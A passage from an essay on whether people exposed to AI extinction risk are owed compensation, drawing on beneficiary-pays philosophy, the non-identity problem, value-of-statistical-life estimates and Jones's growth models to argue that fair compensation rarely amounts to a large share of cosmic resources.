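Even if the people who impose the risk cannot compensate others with stars, perhaps they should not receive any themselves. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a grandson inherit under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. On this view, people who endangered everyone should lose their company shares, their portion of any division of space, or both.

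Taking company shares would take billions from some leaders and nothing from others. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, took no equity in the company, while his co-founder Greg Brockman held a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together held nearly $150 billion at the listing price, which would come to $18 per living person. They have already pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

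The better argument for taking investors' shares is about fairness between people who had the same chance to get rich. Suppose two friends can each invest $10,000 in an AI company valued at $1 billion. One invests, and the other refuses because she thinks the company raises the risk of extinction. If the company reaches $1.5 trillion, the investor's stake could be worth up to $15 million, though he faced no more danger than she did. If he had to forfeit his shares, she would not have missed out on a fortune by acting on her conscience.

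The grandson in *Riggs* knew that murder was a crime, but the investor broke no law, and most people around him approved of investing in new technology. Confiscating property from people who followed the rules in force at the time is unjust in most legal systems, and the prospect of confiscation could discourage investment in safer projects too. A tax on very large gains, announced in advance, would avoid most of this objection and could fit within Open Global Investment.

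Excluding the people who impose the risk from a division of space is easier to defend than taking something they already have. But if 10,000 developers and investors lost their equal shares of the stars, everyone else's share would grow by only about one part in 800,000, or roughly 150 stars each on the lowest estimate of how many stars are reachable.

Completely excluding those who impose the risk would also go further than its principle justifies. An engineer at Anthropic adds to the danger others face, but OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies endanger her as much as they endanger the girl, and nobody asked her whether she accepted that part of the risk.

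## Whether future beneficiaries owe those who bore the risk

The people who later enjoy cosmic resources could compensate those who bore the extinction risk, even if the people who imposed it cannot. Losing a millionth of the reachable stars would make almost no difference to a civilisation spread across them. But most of these later people are not yet born, so they will not have built AI and could not have stopped anyone else from building it. It is therefore not obvious why they should owe anything.

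The *beneficiary-pays principle* is the view that people who benefit from a wrong or a burden can owe something to those who bore it, even if they did not cause it. Philosophers have applied it mainly to injustices such as colonialism and to climate change, where many of the people responsible are dead. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, Caney (2005) finds considerable appeal in making polluters pay but argues that this cannot completely settle who should bear the costs.

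### Benefiting from a wrong

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four farmers on an island who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. The hardest worker grows 700 kilos and the others grow 200 each. One of these three secretly diverts an underground river to take the other two's water, but by mistake she sends it all to one of them. He harvests 400 kilos and the other harvests nothing. The culprit, who has also ruined her own crop, kills herself. The hardest worker has the most to spare, but Butt thinks the lucky neighbour should feed the hungry one, because his extra 200 kilos came from the same act that destroyed the other's crop.

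Butt extends this to victims who are not in desperate need. He argues that people who condemn a wrong but keep what they gained from it are not taking their own condemnation seriously. He adds that the wrongdoer normally has to pay first, and that an innocent beneficiary never has to pay so much that she ends up worse off than if the wrong had not happened. Suppose a man pays £500 to have his driveway resurfaced, but his enemy tricks the paving company into resurfacing his neighbour's instead. If the neighbour would have been willing to pay £200 for the new surface, she may owe the man £200, but not £500.

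Robert Fullinwider invented the driveway case to show the opposite. He thought the neighbour would be generous to pay but had no duty to, because she never asked for the work.

Even if Butt is right, his argument does not clearly cover the girl in Azerbaijan. He uses "victims of injustice" to mean people whom someone has both wronged and harmed. The developers may have wronged her, but if exposure to a risk is not itself a harm and the transition went well, she has no loss for later people to repair. If building AI was justified despite the danger, there may have been no injustice either. Butt's later paper, *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, tentatively extends the principle to losses from blameless acts and bad luck, but the extension still applies only to people who have suffered a loss.

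### Versions from climate ethics

In *Emissions historiques et free-riding*, Gosseries argues that people can owe something for the benefits of past emissions even if the emitters did nothing wrong. He supposes that earlier Americans did not know their emissions would harm anyone and were not to blame. Today's Americans still enjoy the houses, roads and technology those emissions made possible, while today's Bangladeshis suffer the resulting floods. Gosseries calls the Americans *free riders*, meaning people who enjoy a benefit while others bear the burdens that come with it.

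Gosseries imagines three islands called America, Europe and Bangladesh. America makes goods in polluting factories, Europe buys them, and Bangladesh, which trades with neither, suffers from the changed climate. A tidal wave then destroys America, and its last shipment reaches Europe the next day. Gosseries thinks the Europeans are still free riding on Bangladesh, although the polluters are gone. If he is right, today's real Americans can free ride on Bangladesh after the generation that polluted has died.

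Like the Bangladeshis, the girl bore a burden she did not choose. But the Bangladeshis are still suffering when they ask for payment, whereas the extinction risk from the transition is over by the time anyone can use the stars. Gosseries (2014), in *Nations, Generations and Climate Justice*, also grants that assigning responsibility to the descendants of polluters is complicated, even with an approach based on free riding.

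Gosseries treats free riding on one's own predecessors separately. If earlier generations worked to leave their successors better off, he thinks the only sound way to reciprocate is to leave at least as much to the next generation. If people born after the AI transition had such an obligation, they would fulfill it by providing for their own successors, and the girl would get nothing.

Benefits have a smaller role in Caney (2010), *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*. Caney argues that polluters should pay first, and that the wealthy should cover costs that polluters cannot fairly be made to bear, such as those from the emissions of people who have since died. Among the wealthy, those whose fortunes arose in ways that endangered the climate should pay more. Caney compares two equally rich people who object to paying. Both can say that taxes discourage enterprise and restrict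 their freedom, but only one can also say that she acquired her wealth justly.

This comparison would not distinguish one galaxy owner from another, because they would all have their galaxies because of the same transition. Only their ability to pay would then matter. Caney uses ability to pay to decide who should fund protection from a continuing danger, but survivors no longer need protection from the transition.

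Page's *Give it up for climate change* (2012) applies the beneficiary-pays principle to states. Elsewhere, Page argues that developed states should bear much of the cost of preserving forests because their citizens have gained so much from activities that contributed to climate change.

### Whether benefiting matters at all

Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2013), rejects the principle both for climate change and in general. A common objection is that whether a gain and a loss have the same source makes no moral difference. Suppose two of the island's farmers each have 200 kilos to spare, one because of the diverted river and the other because his soil was unusually good that year. Neither earned his surplus or did anything wrong, so it seems arbitrary to charge only the first.

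Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, replies that beneficiaries can have an extra reason to help, because giving up the benefit may defeat the wrongdoer's plan and return to the victim something like what she lost. These reasons are weaker for AI. Developers are not trying to endanger the girl, so paying her would not defeat any plan of theirs, and nobody can return the safety she lacked years earlier.

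Another of Butt's points fits AI better. He thinks beneficiaries should feel the duty most strongly when the wrongdoer acted partly for their sake, as when the man's enemy also wanted his neighbour to have a new driveway. Developers often say they are building AI for the good of future generations. If they mean it, those generations are in the neighbour's position.

Barry and Wiens (2014) object that defenders of the principle have mostly tried to show that benefiting *can* create duties, and have neglected cases in which it is implausible that the beneficiaries owe anything. They propose that innocent beneficiaries owe the victims something only when keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. The lucky farmer meets this condition, because the other farmer will starve if the lucky one keeps the extra crop. Keeping a galaxy does not keep the girl in danger, so on this proposal the galaxy's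 owner owes her nothing for the risk.

### Whether the exposure produced the benefit

As with hazard pay, the difficulty is that the girl's exposure did not help to build AI. Future beneficiaries could still owe her a debt on Butt's account, where it is enough that one wrongful act caused both the victim's loss and the benefit. But the size of the benefit then depends on which act was wrong.

If it was wrong to build advanced AI at all, later people have nearly everything they own in space because of that wrong, assuming nobody could have reached the stars without advanced AI. If the wrong was building it too quickly, they gained only what the haste added. The *baseline*, the alternative course of events against which a benefit is measured, is then a slower and safer transition after which people reach almost the same stars.

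The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* would put only one part in 500 million of it out of reach. On Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, hurrying would save 40 of them. Divided among the living, the stars saved would come to between a quarter of a star and about 24,000 stars each, depending on the estimate of reachable stars. If all the reachable stars counted as the benefit, each person's share would be between 120 million and 12 trillion.

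Under Butt's limit, later people would not have to give up more than they gained from the haste. They might also have gained in other ways from an earlier transition, but most of the benefit of having advanced AI ten years sooner would go to people alive during those ten years.

### Unrequested benefits

H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended a duty of fair play, under which people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share to maintain it. Nozick attacked this duty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign everyone a day to provide entertainment on it. You sometimes listen and enjoy it, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up the day, because you never agreed to the scheme and the entertainment might not have been worth a day's work to you.

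Later people could say the same about AI. Unlike Nozick's neighbours, who worked for the scheme and now want others to take a turn, the girl did no work for the transition. A duty of fair play might support a claim by people who gave up time or money to make AI safe, whether or not they faced any risk of dying.

Gosseries answers Nozick with two conditions. The burden of contributing must not exceed what a person gained, and her contribution must be in proportion to what others contribute for their benefits. If both conditions are met, he does not require her to have accepted the benefits voluntarily. He adds that the Bangladeshis have a stronger case than the neighbours, who chose to run the programme. This does carry over to the girl, who had no choice about taking the risk. A later person cannot tell her that she should have refused it if she wanted compensation.

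Butt discusses a similar complaint by David Hume, who received a bill for repairs to his house that he had not ordered. Hume objected that if he had to pay, tradesmen could repair any house in Edinburgh and charge the owner. Butt agrees that a law requiring such payment would be bad, but thinks a person can act wrongly by keeping a benefit even if nobody may force her to give it up.

To show this, he changes the driveway case. A woman pays £1,000 to have her hedge cut into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy tricks the gardener into cutting her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had meant to order exactly the same peacock for £1,000 but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and answers the door with the cash in an envelope, expecting the gardener. Instead he finds the woman, who explains what happened and asks for the money. Butt reports that some audiences find it obvious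 that the neighbour should pay her, while others strongly deny it.

If the duty is real but nobody may enforce it, the girl's share depends on what later people decide to give her. Butt suggests that a community may differ from an individual, because it can debate and vote on whether to make itself liable for what its predecessors did. A constitution or treaty that reserved stars for living people would go further, since it would bind later people before they could vote on it.

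### People who would not otherwise have existed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit explained why it is hard to say that what people do now makes distant generations better or worse off, a difficulty called the *non-identity problem*. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Anything that changes people's jobs, homes or travel changes who meets whom and when they have children, and Parfit doubted that many people could truthfully say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars.

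The AI transition would probably change people's lives more than railways did, so within a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. Philosophers usually discuss this as a problem for future people's complaints, since a person cannot easily say that a policy made her worse off if she would not have been born without it. It also gives future people an excuse for owing nothing to those who bore the risk. They can deny that the transition made them better off, because without it they would not have existed to be worse off.

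Parfit thought that causing a person to exist could benefit her. But if existence counts as the benefit, Butt's limit no longer protects her. Suppose a thief steals three people's wallets, and two of the victims meet at the police station and later have a daughter. She would not exist without the theft. She could give the third victim most of what she owned and still be no worse off than if the theft had not happened, but nobody thinks she owes that victim anything.

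Butt draws instead on the philosopher Janna Thompson, who argues that people can regret that their existence and possessions came from an injustice without regretting that they exist. Butt points out that they can't undo their existence but can give up their possessions. If an enemy's interference sends a family's estate to the wrong person, it is not enough for her to apologize and keep it. But the rightful heir would have had the estate if nobody had interfered, whereas the girl would not have had a galaxy without the transition.

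Page treats states as the beneficiaries, which avoids much of the difficulty. A country can exist with or without the AI transition and be richer because of it, even if its citizens are entirely different people in each case. It could pay from public funds, and no citizen would have to work out whether she had personally benefited.

Inheritance works similarly. An heir receives what is left of an estate after its debts are paid, and no court asks whether she would have been born if her grandfather had never borrowed the money. However, creditors can take only what the debtor owned, which would include a developer's fortune but not the stars.

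### Repairing a loss or sharing a gain

If these difficulties can be solved and later people do owe something, then on Butt's account their obligation ends once the victims are no longer at a disadvantage or the beneficiaries have none of the benefit left. If the victims lost *L* and the beneficiaries gained *G*, the beneficiaries owe whichever is smaller.

Gosseries (2004), in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding*, considers a case in which past emissions harm the Bangladeshis by 10 units and benefit the Americans by 4. If nobody should have to pay more than she gained, the Americans owe 4. If the aim is to share unchosen gains and losses equally, they owe 7, which leaves both populations 3 units worse off. Gosseries traces such differences to two views of what makes free riding wrong.

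The gain from cosmic resources would be far larger than the loss from bearing the risk. Suppose living people lost 10 units by being exposed to the risk, and a later population of the same size gained 1,000,000. The later population would have to give living people 10 units to repair the loss. It would have to give them 500,005 to share equally, which would leave each population with a net gain of 499,995. Without any risk, sharing equally would still have required a transfer of 500,000. The risk accounts for only 5 of the 500,005 units, and the rest comes from a claim to equality that living people would have had anyway.

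Butt treats beneficiaries' duties as a matter of corrective justice, which is about undoing wrongs and losses. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that these duties can be defended only as a matter of distributive justice, which is about how much each person should have. If so, later people might owe the living a great deal, but the amount would depend on everyone's fair share and very little on who had been in danger.

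Under private law, people must sometimes give up a gain even when it is larger than the victim's loss. Page distinguishes unjust from wrongful enrichment, and thinks wrongful enrichment supports a moral duty to give up profits from exploiting the atmosphere, though not a plausible legal claim. A similar duty could cover profits from endangering everyone. But courts normally take such profits from the wrongdoer, so the duty would fall more naturally on developers than on people born later.

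### Broome's payment from the future

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher and economist John Broome explains how later people could in effect pay earlier people to cut emissions. Suppose that cutting emissions costs people today $100 and spares later people $300 of damage. People today were also going to invest in factories, roads and other things for later people to use. They could invest $100 less and spend the money on themselves, which would cancel the cost of cutting emissions. If the $100 would have grown to $200, later people lose $200 but avoid $300 of damage, so they end up $100 better off.

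Governments could also borrow the money and leave future taxpayers to repay it. Broome and the economist Duncan Foley later proposed a World Climate Bank to organise such lending. Broome does not think this is the fairest solution, because it would pay people to stop causing harm, and he would rather they made the sacrifice. But they have been unwilling to, and he thinks a deal that requires no sacrifice from anyone would be better than continued inaction.

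Under his method, governments could borrow against the wealth they expect after the transition and pay everyone now. That would include people who will not survive the transition and so could never receive a share of the stars. The girl would not have to wait for a share or find a buyer for it.

The living can consume only what exists in their lifetimes, so no loan would let them use a distant galaxy early. When one person borrows, another has to lend, and humanity as a whole can consume more today only by investing less. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $3,500 per person a year. Stopping all investment for a year would be ruinous, and would still give each person only about that much.

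The larger difference is that in Broome's scheme, later people would be compensating people today for a burden that makes the future better. The girl's exposure does not make the future better, because extinction would mean there were no later people. If later people could bargain with people today, they would compensate them for being more careful. A ten-year delay that lowered the extinction risk by one percentage point would gain later people, on average, about five million times as many stars as it lost them.

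The money would then go to people who gave something up for the delay, such as patients who waited longer for a cure and companies that lost profits. This would be a debt of the kind Broome has in mind, but for reducing the risk rather than bearing it.

No one exposes the girl to the risk purely for the future's sake, either. Some developers may want to help later generations, but they also want profits, scientific fame or a lead over their competitors, and many expect to enjoy the results themselves. Broome's model would fit better if the public had knowingly voted to accept the danger mainly to benefit later generations. Later people would then have received something the voters chose to give up for them, although the girl, who had no vote, would still have given nothing.

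### Later humans and digital minds

Of all later humans, those born soon after the transition most plausibly owe the girl something. They may share the world with her for decades, and many will be much richer than their parents. A person born a million years later could compensate her only if medicine had kept her alive that long. Her claim therefore depends mainly on what the first few generations, or the institutions that divide up space for them, set aside.

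Many later beneficiaries might be *digital minds*, which are computer-based minds with experiences or interests of their own. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible. If they are, they might be better suited than humans to living around other stars, and could come to own most of what is there. The non-identity problem applies to them even more clearly than to humans, because a mind that runs on advanced AI could not have existed if nobody had built that AI.

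Copying also makes it hard to base their debts on the benefit of existing. Suppose a digital mind owns one galaxy and makes a thousand copies of itself to share it. If each copy owed the girl for having been created, copying would multiply her claim a thousandfold without adding any resources. If the debt were instead owed from the galaxy's resources, it would stay the same however many minds lived there.

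Whoever makes digital minds might also be able to choose what those minds want. A company could create minds that most enjoyed giving their possessions to the people who lived through the transition. On Butt's account, a beneficiary decides for herself how much she has gained, but these minds' generosity would reflect only what the company had designed them to want.

A digital mind that owned nothing could not compensate those who bore the risk. If a company had created it during the transition and made it work or suffer against its interests, it might itself be owed compensation from the same cosmic resources the girl claims.

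## How much bearing the risk is worth

Even if someone owes the girl in Azerbaijan compensation and can pay it in stars, she may be due very little. The last premise of the argument for a large share is that the compensation owed is large even compared with everything a civilisation could reach. Death takes everything a person has, so a serious chance of it might seem to justify almost unlimited compensation. One way to test this is to estimate her *reservation price*, the smallest payment that would leave her no worse off, in her own judgment, for accepting the risk.

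### The value of a statistical life

People often accept small risks of death for money or convenience, and economists use these choices to estimate what safety is worth to them. The *value of a statistical life* is the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* considers a typical policy that lowers each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 for that, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death.

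That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since adjusted it for prices and real incomes. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, no longer puts a money value on lives saved when it sets clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its past estimates were too uncertain.

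Multiplying $14.2 million by a 10% risk gives $1.42 million per person, more than 700 times what each living person would get from dividing up the six big AI and chip companies. For 8.2 billion people, the total is about $11.6 quadrillion, or roughly 24 times all the wealth in the world. The people who impose the risk could not pay nearly that much, but a civilisation with the resources of even one star might find the sum trivial.

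### Why multiplying fails for large risks

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for very small changes in their risk of death. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of COVID-19 policy, adjusts this rate for changes in risk of nearly 1 in 100 in a single year. Those changes are several orders of magnitude larger than the ones US regulators usually consider, and a 10% risk of extinction is about ten times larger still.

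Simple multiplication overstates what people would pay to avoid a large risk, because they cannot pay more than they have. Someone with $60,000 cannot pay $1.42 million. Multiplication also understates what people would accept for bearing the risk, since it implies that a person would agree to certain death for $14.2 million.

A person's reservation price rises faster than the risk because she can enjoy the payment only if she survives, and because each additional dollar is worth less to her than the last. Additional power also seems to be worth less and less. Bostrom and colleagues remark that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

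### The price when only survivors collect

Let *p* be the probability of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's present consumption. If *v* is 6, a year of life is worth six times what she consumes in it. Suppose that survivors will consume λ times as much as they do now for the rest of their lives, and that being dead has a utility of zero. She is no worse off for taking the risk if

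(1 − *p*) × *u*(λ) = *u*(1),

where *u*(1) is the utility of her present consumption and *u*(λ) is the utility of the higher amount.

Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Then *u*(λ) = *v* + ln λ, and the equation becomes

ln λ = *vp* / (1 − *p*).

This is the earlier formula for a payment that goes only to survivors, with her life as the loss and ln λ as the value to her of the extra consumption. If *v* is 6 and the risk is 10%, ln λ is 0.67 and λ is about 1.9. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would need roughly $38,000 more. At a risk of 50%, ln λ is 6 and λ is about 400, so she would need $16 million a year. By simple multiplication, she would need 1.6 times her present consumption at 10% and only 4 times at 50%.

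Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value by *relative risk aversion*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of her next dollar to a quarter instead of a half. Then *u*(λ) = *v* + 1 − 1/λ, and solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − *p*) / (1 − (*v* + 1)*p*).

At a 10% risk, λ is 3. As the risk approaches 1/7, or about 14.3%, λ grows without limit, and at or above 1/7 no finite sum is enough. Her present life is worth 6 units and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 7, so at a risk above 1/7 she would lose more than one unit on average to gain one.

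| Extinction risk | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3 | no sum is enough |
| 14% | 2.7 | 43 | no sum is enough |
| 50% | about 400 | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |
| 90% | about 3 × 10^23 | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The table shows how many times her present consumption a survivor would need as compensation for the risk. At a 1% risk, the columns hardly differ, and simple multiplication also works well. At 10%, the answer depends heavily on risk aversion, and if risk aversion is above 2.5, nothing could compensate her.

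### Whose value of life

The figure of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2023). He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and divides that yearly value by yearly consumption of about $40,000. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), uses the same $10 million but puts consumption at $56,000, which gives 4.5. Using the Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million instead would raise the result to 5.9. If 4.5 is right, bearing a 10% risk requires 1.6 times present consumption under logarithmic utility and twice present consumption with a risk aversion of 2. The limit with a risk aversion of 2 rises from 14% to 18%.

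These figures are for the United States. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) found only 26 relevant studies for 172 countries that had recently been classed as low- or middle-income. Analysts usually take a figure from a richer country and adjust it only for the difference in income.

If the girl's family consumes $4,000 per person a year, a tenth of the American figure, *v* falls to 3.7 under logarithmic utility. She would then accept a 10% risk for about $2,000 more a year, against $38,000 for the American. Paying each person the least she would accept would give the dentist in Zurich far more than the girl for the same danger. With a risk aversion of 2, the model fails for the girl because *v* becomes negative, which implies that her life is not worth living. Paying everyone the American price avoids both problems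 and would cost little more, given even a small part of one star's energy.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, not how much compensation anyone should receive for bearing it. But everyone in his models has the same consumption and faces the same risk, so the most risk the society should accept is also the most each person should accept.

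In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year while people use it, but each year of use carries the same small chance of killing everyone, and the society chooses when to stop. Because people value their lives more as they get richer, a risk worth taking at first may not be worth taking later. With a yearly risk of 1% and logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about 1 in 3. With the same yearly risk but a risk aversion of 2, the society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society never starts using AI, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

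In his second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
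|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, to 7.1%. That limit is half of the 1/7 calculated above because people in Jones's model would grow richer even without AI, so they have less to gain from it. If ordinary growth were zero, his equation would give exactly 1/7.

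Jones also assumes no extinction risk without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, for instance by producing safeguards sooner. If a world without advanced AI had a 3% risk and an AI transition had a 10% risk, a person would need compensation only for the difference. Under logarithmic utility, she would then need 1.6 times her present consumption instead of 1.9.

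### What an equal share of the stars would cover

People use energy at an average rate of about 2,400 watts each, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the reachable stars were all like the Sun, an equal share would provide roughly 10^31 to 10^33 times as much energy as a person uses now, based on Bostrom and colleagues' range for the number of those stars. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even a tenfold error would hardly change the results below.

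If consumption rose in proportion to energy, an equal share of cosmic resources would compensate a person for an extinction risk of 92 to 93% under logarithmic utility. This gives little support for a very large claim, because a single star would compensate for almost as much risk. Dividing the Sun's output equally among everyone alive would compensate for a risk of about 84%, and the other 10^18 to 10^20 stars would add less than ten percentage points.

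Compensating everyone for a 10% risk would take about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output under logarithmic utility, and one part in 10 trillion with a risk aversion of 2. Even the 400-fold increase for a 50% risk would take less than a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagine for everyone would cover a 10% risk for the average American under logarithmic utility, if added to her current consumption. For the girl, it would cover a risk of almost 40%. Providing this income to everyone would leave 95% of the world's output for other purposes.

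With a risk aversion of 2, raising consumption to ten times its present level would compensate a person for a 13.0% risk of extinction. A hundred times would compensate for 14.2%, and an equal share of the reachable universe for 14.3%. The risk also levels off this way when risk aversion is between 1 and 2. At 1.1, one star each would compensate for a 62.4% risk, and the whole equal share for 62.5%.

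It is therefore hard to derive a very large claim from the risk. At most levels of risk, either a tiny fraction of one star's output is enough to make the risk acceptable to the people who bear it, in which case their claim is real but small, or no amount is enough, and the natural conclusion is that nobody should impose the risk on them. Only within a narrow band of risks would billions of stars be too few and an equal share of everything be enough.

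A defender might answer that people who can never receive full compensation should at least get as much as possible. But with a risk aversion of 2, a hundredfold increase in consumption gives 99% of the benefit of unlimited wealth. Even the most generous partial compensation would use about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Longer lives

In Jones's model, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion is 2. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, so someone who could live for millions of years might keep finding uses for more resources.

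At first, medicine rather than energy would limit how long people live. The Sun alone could meet humanity's current energy use about 19 trillion times over. But stars burn out, and a person who outlived the Sun might need stored energy to stay alive. Her lifespan could then depend on how much of it she owned.

But if every extra year is as good as the last, someone with 40 years left would need about four and a half more years to make up for a 10% risk, and about 4,000 more for a 99% risk. Neither would take a galaxy's worth of resources. The more good she can get out of extra resources, the fewer she needs as compensation.

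The amount would be much larger if the risk threatened a much longer life. Suppose a slower, perfectly safe transition would have given her a galaxy and a life as long as its energy lasted. Compensating her for a 10% risk of losing that life would take another ninth of a galaxy. That is an enormous amount, but only because she would have had a galaxy anyway, and her claim to that galaxy would have to rest on something other than the risk.

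### New goods

The limit of 1/7 also assumes that unlimited consumption of today's goods is the best that life can offer, but new products can make better lives possible. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. However many horses its members have, their lives may never be as good as those of ordinary people today, who have medicine and many other things that no number of horses can replace.

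This may already have happened. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use changes in the value of a statistical life to estimate how much well-being has grown in the United States since 1940. They find that it has grown more than fivefold, whereas applying a bounded utility function to ordinary consumption growth gives only a doubling. New and better goods are a natural explanation for the difference. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the same method would imply that well-being had fallen by more than half.

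If new goods doubled the upper limit from 7 units to 14, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 14% to 57%. But the improvement would come from inventing the goods, and a person would need only enough resources to buy them. In Trammell's model, she spreads her spending evenly across products, so buying a thousand times as many products would take a thousand times the spending. Using up a galaxy this way would take an enormous number of products, or a few that each need a galaxy's energy. Without such products, more stars would do little for her.

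### Descendants and projects

Most people want their children and grandchildren to outlive them, and extinction would also prevent that. In one version of his 2025 model, Jones includes a future generation as large as the present one, which triples what is at stake. If *v* rises from 6 to 18 and the payment only increases a person's own consumption, she would need 7.4 times her current consumption to accept a 10% risk under logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest risk she would accept for any payment falls from 14% to about 5%. Concern for descendants is therefore a stronger reason for a ban than for giving people a share of distant stars.

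Someone might value the life of each of her possible descendants as much as her own, however many there are. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support about 10^35 biological human lives, or about 10^25 for every person now alive. With a 10% risk of extinction, she would lose 10^24 of those lives on average. To make up for this, she would need a ninth more descendants than she would otherwise have had. That is impossible if they would have used all the stars anyway, so she has strong reason to demand more caution instead.

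Projects are a harder case for the dilemma. Suppose a woman with a risk aversion of 2 faces a 20% risk. To be compensated, she needs a life worth 7.5 units if she survives, and consumption alone cannot bring her above 7. But she has always wanted to fill a galaxy with gardens, and doing so would be worth 0.6 units to her, a tenth of the value of her present life. Ten times her present consumption would bring her to 6.9, and the galaxy would bring her to 7.5, so the right compensation for her includes a galaxy.

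So the dilemma does not cover people who want something very expensive that is worth only a modest amount to them. At a 10% risk, even this woman would not need a galaxy, since tripling her consumption would be enough. And if compensation depended on such wishes, she would get a galaxy while a neighbour who wanted only a few good meals would get just those, although both had faced the same danger.

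### If the risk is much higher

Under logarithmic utility, fair compensation for bearing the risk reaches one star per person when the risk is about 90%. It reaches an equal share of everything at about 92 or 93%, depending on the number of reachable stars. At Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95%, survivors would need at least 10^49 times their present consumption, far more than an equal share would provide even on Ord's highest count of stars.

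A claim to galaxies thus requires a risk within a few percentage points of 90% and utility that is logarithmic or very close to it. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing in such cases because, under it, a society could accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Economists can also use the value of life to estimate how much people should spend on safety before the outcome is known. In a 2025 paper, Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The example assumes that people care only about their own lives.

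On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Including one future generation raises the figure to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

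These percentages look too high for a 1% risk. Output per American is about $85,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of that for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. Each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The model seems to count only one year of spending as the cost, instead of ten. With this corrected, the best amount in the main example would be zero, though it would be 15.8% again if the risk were 10%.

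At that level of risk, if spending worked as well as Jones assumes, the average American would be better off paying about $13,000 a year for safety while the spending could still save her life. The girl's family has $4,000 a year per person and could not pay anywhere near that much, but the girl would gain the same protection if richer people paid.

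## What people could have demanded if their consent had been required

A woman who would sell her house for $300,000 can still ask for $400,000 if she knows that the buyer would pay $500,000. Sellers normally get part of the gain from a sale, not just the least they would accept. If AI developers had needed permission from everyone they endangered, the girl in Azerbaijan could also have asked for more than the least she would accept. This is the strongest argument for a very large share, because the amount she could have asked for depends on how much the transition is worth rather than on how bad the risk is.

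### Property rules and liability rules

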